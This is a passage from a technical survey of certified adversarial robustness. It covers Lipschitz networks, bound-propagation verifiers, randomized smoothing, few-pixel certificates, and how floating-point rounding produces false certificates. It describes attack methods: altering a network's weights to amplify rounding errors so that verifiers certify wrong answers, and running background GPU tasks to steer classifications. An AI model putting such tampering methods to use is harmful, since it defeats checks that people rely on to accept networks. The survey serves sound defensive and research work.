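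Ordinary convolutions don't fit this design. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges of the image preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

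A normal training step would make the matrices slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier methods restored orthogonality with heavy computation. LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with the first few terms of a power series. These terms are enough because training steps in large networks are small, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to 2 billion weights this way.

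The design reduces accuracy. The largest network labelled 57 percent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Calculating bounds and splitting cases

Other methods cover only the box of allowed changes around one image, rather than limiting the steepness everywhere. The aim is to prove that the correct class has the highest score throughout that box.

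Take a tiny network in which only one pixel changes, by an amount t between −1 and 1, and the lead of the correct class is

0.6 − ReLU(t) + 2 × ReLU(t − 0.5).

The lead is smallest at t = 0.5, where it is 0.1, so the answer never changes. A program could try to prove this in three stages:

1. **Ranges.** The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. The lead is therefore at least 0.6 − 1 + 0, or −0.4. This isn't a proof, because it combines the worst value of each unit even though no single t produces both.
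2. **Straight lines.** Between t = −1 and t = 1, ReLU(t) is never above (t + 1)/2, and ReLU(t − 0.5) is never below (t − 0.5)/4. Substituting these lines keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same t. It raises the lower bound to −0.15, which is still not enough.
3. **Splitting.** The program now treats negative and positive t separately. For negative t, both units are off and the lead is exactly 0.6. For positive t, the first unit outputs t itself, and the line (t − 0.5)/2 is a valid lower bound for the second. The lead is then at least 0.6 − t + (t − 0.5), or 0.1. Both halves have a positive bound, so the certificate is complete.

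Real verifiers do the same for thousands of units, passing the lines from layer to layer and repeating the calculation for each rival class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading tool, α,β-CROWN. It runs these calculations on graphics processors and uses gradients to choose the slopes of the lines. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and uses each case's conditions to recalculate the bounds.

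For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use a mixed-integer solver, which represents each undecided ReLU by a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. With enough time, such methods either prove robustness or find a counterexample. But n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 units.

### Why the exact problem is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

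The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of such units, one per clause, is zero exactly when every clause holds.

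The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1. To exclude these, the network computes ReLU(A) − 2 × ReLU(A − 0.5) for each input A, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A method that could always decide quickly whether a ReLU network can produce a given output would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

This result is about the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100.

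### Certifying with noise

Randomized smoothing works for networks too large or complicated for the other methods, because it needs only their answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing network:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every channel, many times over.
2. Run the network on each noisy copy and answer with the most common label.
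3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p on the true share of noisy copies that get this label, at a chosen level of confidence.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer within an L2 distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian number stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. A one-level change to every channel of a 224×224 photograph has a size of 1.52, so this certificate doesn't cover it. Covering it at the same noise level would take a p of about 99.88 percent.

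The formula is the same as the flat-boundary rule from the noise experiments, but here it is a theorem. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The share with the original label falls fastest if all the other labels lie beyond a flat plane perpendicular to the direction of movement. In that worst case, moving the image by 0.5 lowers the share from 99 to about 91 percent, and moving it by 1.16 lowers it to 50 percent. With any other arrangement, the original label keeps at least as large a share.

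The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. The original network may still misclassify inputs very close to the image, in regions too thin to affect the vote.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.993, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius is 1.91. A larger σ would certify a larger radius from the same counts, but σ = 0.5 already adds noise with a standard deviation of about 127 levels per channel, which hides much of the picture.

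### What nearby boundaries do to the three methods

A correct certificate cannot extend beyond the nearest decision boundary. Changing each channel by at most a quarter of an intensity level reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 17.8 percent, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 17.8 percent of the photographs tested at that distance. Certifying a useful distance usually requires a network trained for that purpose.

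In a Lipschitz certificate, overestimating the constant also shrinks the certified radius by the same factor. If the decision boundary is 0.2 away from the input but the constant is ten times too high, the certified radius is at most 0.02.

Bound propagation slows down most when the smallest lead is close to zero. If the constant in the tiny network were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the straight lines would prove robustness without splitting. If it were 0.4, the lead would fall to −0.1 at t = 0.5, and a simple search would find the counterexample. The slow cases are in between, where the network is robust but the bounds can't yet prove it, or where the counterexamples fill a very small region.

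Smoothing is the least sensitive to thin regions of error, because few noisy copies of the image fall in them. But a broad region of another class close to the image can lower p a lot, and smoothing gives no certificate once p is one half or less.

An image without a certificate may still be robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity changes of up to two levels. Certified accuracy was 66.0 percent for the standard network and 60.3 percent for a wider one, but verification ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the test pictures for the standard network and 14.3 percent for the wider one. If all the unresolved pictures were robust, the figures would be 72.6 and 74.6 percent, so the wider network could be the more robust of the two.

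A failed attack does not prove robustness, however many changes it tested. The competition's SoundnessBench tests include counterexamples designed to be hard for standard gradient attacks to find. In these 60 tasks, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and PyRAT found seven. NeuralSAT found 13, but the organisers penalised it on eight other tasks for incorrect or unsupported verdicts.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

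The table lists the certified accuracy of recent networks at standard distances. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images and 200 classes.

| Pictures and distance | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
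| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, L-infinity 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L2 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L2 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

Of the three L2 distances for CIFAR-10, 72/255 is the smallest that covers a one-level change to every channel. The results at these distances come from a single network with 512 million weights, trained with extra pictures from a diffusion model. A smaller LipNeXt network, with 256 million weights and no generated pictures, had 73.2 percent certified accuracy at 36/255 and 43.3 percent at 108/255. The extra data therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the larger network accounts for part of the gain.

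The two ImageNet rows describe different networks because Hu and colleagues trained one for each distance. The certificate at distance 1 covers a one-level change to about 65,000 of the 150,528 channel values in a 224×224 photograph. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2 percent at that distance.

LipNeXt labels 57 percent of the ImageNet photographs correctly but certifies only 41.2 percent at a distance of 36/255. A version that answered only when it had a certificate would withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers.

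Randomized smoothing does better on ImageNet. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified 71 percent of photographs at an L2 distance of 0.5, more than three times as far as 36/255. They made many noisy copies of each photograph, used a diffusion model to remove the noise, and ran an ordinary classifier on the results. Because the method relies on sampling, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and requires running both networks many times, whereas LipNeXt needs only one pass and no sampling.

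The gap between certificates and attacks is widest for L-infinity changes. At eight levels, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.5 percent, while one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks has 71 percent accuracy under attack. These are different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how many robust pictures a verifier missed. Training for certification favours networks whose bounds are easy to calculate, which can lower accuracy.

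### How far the verifiers reach

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. The 2026 results list 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which had won every year since 2021, came first again with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT third with 1,813.6. Vibecheck's makers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written mainly by instructing an AI.

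The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six sets of image tasks.

| Networks and pictures | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Six networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
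| Binary networks, traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These shares do not measure certified accuracy, because the organisers and teams chose many of the tasks for their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 tasks, for example, leave out pictures that a basic version of the bound calculation could certify.

VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, with 138 million weights. Its tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The number of weights alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a small enough change to the input leaves few ReLUs undecided even in a large network.

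Transformers remain much harder to verify. The two in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 tasks unresolved when each colour channel of a pixel could change by at most one level.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but this isn't strong evidence of a breakthrough. The tasks' designers had already removed most pictures for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the tasks may therefore fail to expose a verifier that gives false proofs. ACT also solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 tasks and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Even a verifier whose method is mathematically correct can produce false certificates because of rounding errors.

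A verifier can also run out of time before it reaches an answer. Before the competition, one of the organisers used α,β-CROWN to check 10,000 pictures for each of six networks trained for certification. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, and those tasks alone used about five weeks of running time.

### Differences between training runs

In their 2026 study, Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits with the same design and settings but different random seeds. They stopped each run once it reached 99.4 percent accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test pictures with a limit of five minutes per picture.

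The networks' accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L-infinity distance of 0.007 on the scale of the networks' inputs, their certified share averaged 54.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

The choice of distance makes this spread look especially large. The average certified share fell from 81.6 percent at 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points for each 0.001. A network whose boundaries were 0.001 closer than average could so lose about 30 points. The seeds changed the distance that α,β-CROWN could certify by perhaps 15 percent. The difference still matters to anyone who needs a certificate at a fixed distance.

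Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detected frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation was smaller, between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the distance.

Le and Cao then compared these spreads with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including the eight-point gain in *LipNeXt*. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that many of these gains may be no larger than the differences between seeds.

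The comparison is weaker than it looks because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while the 11 papers mostly concern methods designed to make certification easier, whose results may vary less from run to run. Some of the unproved pictures may also be robust but need more than five minutes to verify, so part of the spread could come from how hard each network is to verify. Still, the study gives a good reason to train several copies of a network before claiming a small improvement.

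Picking the best seed may not help with new pictures. When Le and Cao split the test pictures in half, networks that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Chance could account for much of the low correlation, because each half had only 50 pictures and the networks typically differed by about six points.

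### Certifying changes to a few pixels

Certificates for small L2 or L-infinity changes don't cover drastic changes to a few pixels. Turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1, so a certificate with a radius of 0.14 doesn't cover it. A few-pixel certificate has to cover every choice of pixels and every value they can take. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 28×28 picture.

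*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking every set of five pixels one by one. It first uses straight-line bounds to work out how much each pixel could reduce the lead of the correct class. Adding the five largest reductions gives the worst case for any five pixels. If the lead stays positive after subtracting that total, this one calculation certifies the picture.

If it doesn't, FocusBranch splits the problem in one of two ways. The first is to fix the position of one changed pixel, creating a separate case for each position. Most pixels have little influence, so in most cases one of the five changes has little effect and the bound improves. FocusBranch can then fix a second pixel in the cases that remain, and so on.

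The other way is to check overlapping groups. Suppose two of the changed pixels lie among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. Each of the six possible pairs lies inside at least one of the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, so three proofs can replace six if the bounds for the larger groups are tight enough. FocusBranch first tests a sample of cases to estimate which strategy will be faster, and gives the hardest cases to an exact solver.

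FocusBranch certified 641 of 740 pictures of digits and clothing across 11 networks, with five changed pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per picture. The best earlier tool certified 375. The 740 excluded pictures for which an attack had already found a counterexample, so the 87 percent success rate isn't certified accuracy. For one network, an attack had ruled out 43 of 100 digits, and FocusBranch certified 52 of the remaining 57.

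Training can make certificates easier to find without making known attacks much less successful. Deng and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a version retrained against few-pixel attacks. When the attack could change five pixels, it left 68 pictures as candidates for certification with the original network and 70 with the retrained one. The number of pictures certified rose from 47 to 61.

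Colour pictures are harder to certify, because each pixel has three channels that can change across their whole range. Deng and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on ten pictures, with at most three changed pixels. The network labelled nine correctly. Known attacks changed its answer on four of these, and FocusBranch certified four of the remaining five.

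## Do the guarantees hold in the arithmetic that computers use?

Most certificates are proofs about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the program that labels an image computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. If the ideal network would label an image "cat" by a very narrow margin, the program may label it "dog".

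### How rounding turns a slope into a staircase

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a fixed count of binary digits and a power of two. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision. The number 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217, needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it to 2²⁴ before subtracting. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. The order of the steps also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

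Rounding also creates jumps. In exact arithmetic, (1 + x) − 1 equals x, so its graph is a straight line with slope 1. In single precision, the graph is a staircase. The result is 0 for every x from 0 to 2⁻²⁴, which is about 0.00000006. At the next number the format can store, only 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ higher, the result jumps to about 0.00000012, a rise about 17 million times as large as the change in x.

A network's computed scores behave the same way, although its exact scores are continuous. Rounding can make the scores of two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. A computer can store only finitely many inputs, so there is a steepest jump, but a Lipschitz constant large enough to cover it would be useless for certification.

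Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, plotted this effect by changing one input value of an image by up to a millionth in either direction. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have followed straight lines. The computed scores instead fluctuated erratically, and the pattern differed among five standard ways of computing the same network.

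### The first false certificates

A false certificate declares an image robust even though the network, as run on a computer, gives a different answer for some image within the certified distance. Jia and Rinard were the first to search systematically for false certificates. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is based on a mixed-integer solver and can certify images up to the decision boundary. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, took the allowed change that came closest to flipping the answer, and added tiny random changes until the answer flipped.

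They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 pictures with all five ways of running the networks, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those successes. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, could not certify any of the dimmed digits, so it issued no false certificates for them.

The dimmed images were unusual, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates for unaltered test images. They searched for a misclassified input near each image, then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to exactly that distance, which it never was. For an ordinary digit classifier, a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 16 percent.

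That share overstates the problem a little, because Jin and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic to measure the distances, so some of their counterexamples may lie just outside the certified radius. When they measured distances more strictly for linear digit classifiers, the highest success rate fell from 23 to 0.16 percent. Both studies also chose cases where the certified radius reached almost exactly to the decision boundary, which would rarely happen with a radius fixed in advance.

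Rounding in the verifier's own calculation is fairly easy to handle. Jin and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The verifier then reports the smallest radius consistent with those limits. This reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Rounding in the network being certified is a separate problem, which a verifier can miss even if its own calculation has no errors.

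### Does a cautious certificate leave enough room?

The radius that a Lipschitz certificate guarantees is usually much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary, and this gap might be large enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

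Murray used three ordinary single-precision networks, which classified handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 images. The search started at a test image, crossed the nearest decision boundary it found, and worked back along the line to a pair of inputs on either side of that boundary. It looked for pairs that the network labelled differently even though the certifier declared one input robust up to a distance that included the other.

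It found such pairs for all three networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. The certified distances ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Changing one channel by one level is a change of 0.004, about 2,000 times the largest of these distances. The certificates were therefore false, but only at distances far too small to matter for stored images.

The distances were below 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision but ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009 in half precision, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. The largest was larger than a one-level change to one channel.

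Murray then searched for counterexamples that could affect someone using the certifier normally. This second search started from certified test images, used the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and considered only valid 8-bit images. It found no counterexample for any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but very few are likely to exist, because the rounding errors in these networks are tiny and would have to overcome both the margin left after the certificate's check and the check's overestimate of steepness.

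An attacker who controls the network's weights can make those errors much larger. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its exact scores hardly changed but its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, the search found another 8-bit image within the standard radius that the network labelled differently. The same kind of tampering produced 204 false certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9 percent of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates.

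Neither the accuracy nor the certificates would have revealed the tampering. The Lipschitz constants were unchanged, and the certifier did not check the size of the rounding errors. This is a risk for anyone who uses a certificate to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

### Allowing for rounding in the certificate

Murray's repair keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds an allowance for rounding. In the earlier example, the cat score leads the dog score by 3, and that lead can shrink by at most 30 per unit of distance. At a radius of 0.09, a lead of at least 0.3 remains, so the ordinary check passes. The new check also subtracts two limits on the rounding error, one at the image itself and one that holds everywhere within the radius. If each limit is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 remains and the certificate is still valid, but if each is 0.2, they add up to more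 than the remaining 0.3 and the check fails.

The check needs both limits because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network. The proof starts from the computed lead at the image and allows for rounding to get the exact lead there. It then uses the Lipschitz constant to cover the exact lead at every other input within the radius, and allows for rounding again to get the computed lead at those inputs.

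Murray calculates the limits one layer at a time. Each layer can increase the error it receives, and it adds new errors that grow with the size of the numbers and the length of the sums. The calculation also checks that no number becomes too large for the format to store. The result covers every input in the neighbourhood, including those that nobody has run through the network.

These limits assume the worst case at every layer, so they can be much larger than the actual errors. To tighten them, Murray also runs the network in double precision before deployment and measures how much the single-precision values differ. The table gives the share of test images certified with each method, including images that the network mislabels.

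| Pictures | L2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Few certificates are lost without the measurements except on CIFAR-10, where more than half are. Murray attributes this loss to the length of the inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the characters. Longer inputs produce larger numbers inside the network, which require a larger allowance for rounding. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

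Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates were probably correct, since the search among 8-bit images found no counterexample to any of them. The allowance removed no certificates in double precision, but in half precision it was so large that the method certified nothing.

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified no images for the tampered networks at the standard radii. It takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. GPUPoly, an older verifier, can also allow for rounding, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in single precision fell from 41.3 to 3.0 percent, even though Murray had adjusted it to undercount some rounding errors. Murray's method with measurements fell only from 36.0 to 27.5 percent, and it covered a larger set of changes.

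So far, Murray has tested the method only on fully connected ReLU networks, and the CIFAR-10 network labels just 58 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading competition verifier, α,β-CROWN, assumes exact arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations. Its published certificates are therefore proofs only about networks computed without rounding, even if rounding would overturn very few of them.

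### When the order of addition changes

A network can give different scores on different machines, even in the same number format. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part in parallel and then combines the results. As *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains, one GPU usually repeats its results exactly, but another model of GPU may split the sum differently.

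Some programs also combine the parts in whatever order they finish, using operations called atomic additions, so the order can change between identical runs on one machine. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied whether this can change a classifier's answer.

They began with a linear classifier that adds 1,000 products, and placed inputs exactly on its boundary. The correct sum was always zero, but the computed sum was slightly positive or negative depending on the order of addition. They then moved the inputs away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². In 1,000 repeated runs, the class stopped changing after 700 steps. When they tried a larger set of orders, it stopped changing after 2,400 steps, a distance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary.

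Other work running on the same GPU can affect the order in which it adds numbers. By choosing a suitable background task, Shanmugavelu and colleagues made a classifier assign inputs near the decision boundary to the class they wanted in at least 82.7 percent of runs, without changing the inputs, the weights or the program.

The researchers also tested graph networks, which classify items from the links between them. One network labelled an average of 316 out of 500 items correctly after an attack on the inputs, and 303 when they also ran a chosen background task. Their main claim is that ignoring such effects can overstate robustness by up to 4.6 percent, but the relative drop from 316 to 303 is 4.1 percent. Without a chosen task, average accuracy over 10,000 runs was practically the same as with a fixed order of addition, so ordinary variation between runs had little effect. None of these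 experiments used an image classifier.

Tampering can make the order matter far more. Szász and colleagues built digit classifiers that behaved normally in one computing environment and gave wrong answers in another. One was 98.11 percent accurate in double precision and 0.11 percent accurate in single precision. Another, run on a GPU with the PyTorch library, was 0.11 percent accurate when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten at a time.

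They gave the altered networks to ten verifier set-ups, several of which already allowed for rounding when they bounded the exact scores. All ten missed the network that responded to a change of precision. If the exact number format and order of addition are known, a verifier can avoid such errors by using them in its own calculation. If the order can vary, the verifier must cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. Murray's limits hold for any order, so they don't require this search, but they assume that each operation follows the standard rounding rules, which some specialised GPU circuits don't follow.

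### Jumps in language models

Language models have the same problem when two possible next tokens (words or parts of words) have nearly equal scores. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the embeddings in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside a model. The researchers recorded the final list of numbers from which each model calculates its scores.

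They describe three regimes, which depend on the size of the change:

- **Constant.** Rounding erases the smallest changes, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- **Chaotic.** Slightly larger changes survive the first rounding, and the layers amplify the resulting errors. The output jumps by an amount that hardly depends on the direction of the change.
- **Signal-dominated.** For still larger changes, the network's real response outweighs the rounding errors, and some directions have much more effect than others.

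In single precision, the constant regime around one Llama input ended at changes of about 10⁻¹⁰. Across directions in the plane that Islam and colleagues describe, this limit ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹, about a factor of four, although they write that it varied by "four orders of magnitude". The same regimes appeared at larger changes in lower precision and at smaller changes in double precision.

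Islam and colleagues started from the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered its embedding until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then varied the embedding in two directions by up to 10⁻⁸, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which token ranked first at each of about 40,000 points. This flat slice of the embedding space contained 861 separate regions, and 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points had different top tokens. With a single straight boundary, at most about half a percent would have differed.

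Over a distance of 10⁻⁸, the ideal model's scores should change almost in a straight line, so it should have only two regions with a nearly straight boundary between them. The rest of the pattern, with its hundreds of regions, comes from rounding. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. A single measurement of the model's steepness gave a value above 900, but averaging 100 slightly shifted measurements gave about 600, close to the 615 they had calculated from the model's derivatives.

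The result also depended on the near tie. For ordinary prompts, the top token led by an average of between 0.5 and 1.0, and similarly small changes hardly reduced that lead. The experiment also changed internal embeddings by amounts that no change of wording could produce. It shows what rounding does at a boundary, but it doesn't measure how often real prompts are that close to one. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains failure rates of 23 to 31 percent in systems where several language models work together, but they ran no experiments on such systems.

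Rounding affects language models in everyday use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Willison (2025) quotes its conclusion that the main cause is the varying number of requests a server processes together, not atomic additions, which are usually absent. The batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded.

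When one token changes, a language model continues from different text, so a small difference can grow into a different answer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites tests of a language model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format, where changes in batch size and in the number and type of GPUs changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points. An image classifier gives only one answer per picture, so there are far fewer chances for its top two scores to be nearly tied.

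### When rounding matters in practice

Rounding can change the classifier's answer for an image only if the margin, the gap between the top two scores, is smaller than the rounding error. Suppose the margins in a set of photographs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If rounding can change the margin by 0.000001, it can change the answer for about one photograph in ten million. If a shorter number format raises the error to 0.01, that rises to about one in a thousand.

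Tests on actual hardware also suggest that differences in arithmetic rarely change the class. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compared a processor and a GPU on 25,820 altered recordings, all of which had changed the classifier's answer. The two devices gave the same label for 99.9 percent of them, and for all 100 unaltered recordings. An attack that works on one device will therefore usually work on another, unless the altered input lies almost exactly on the decision boundary.

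Rounding does not explain why small pixel changes can flip the answer of an ordinary image classifier running in single precision. The changes that flip its answers on photographs are thousands of times larger than the distances at which Murray found rounding errors, and they would flip the ideal network's answers too. Rounding is unlikely to make a certificate for such a network fail at a normal radius, but a certificate that doesn't allow for rounding isn't a proof about the running program.

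The allowance matters when the weights come from someone untrusted, when the network uses a 16-bit format, or when the certified region reaches almost to the decision boundary. Running the network in double precision makes the errors much smaller. Fixing the order of addition makes results repeatable, but it reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 percent in one language-model system. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, so that rounding each result to the nearest grid point removes the error. The verifier and the running network would then compute exactly the same function.
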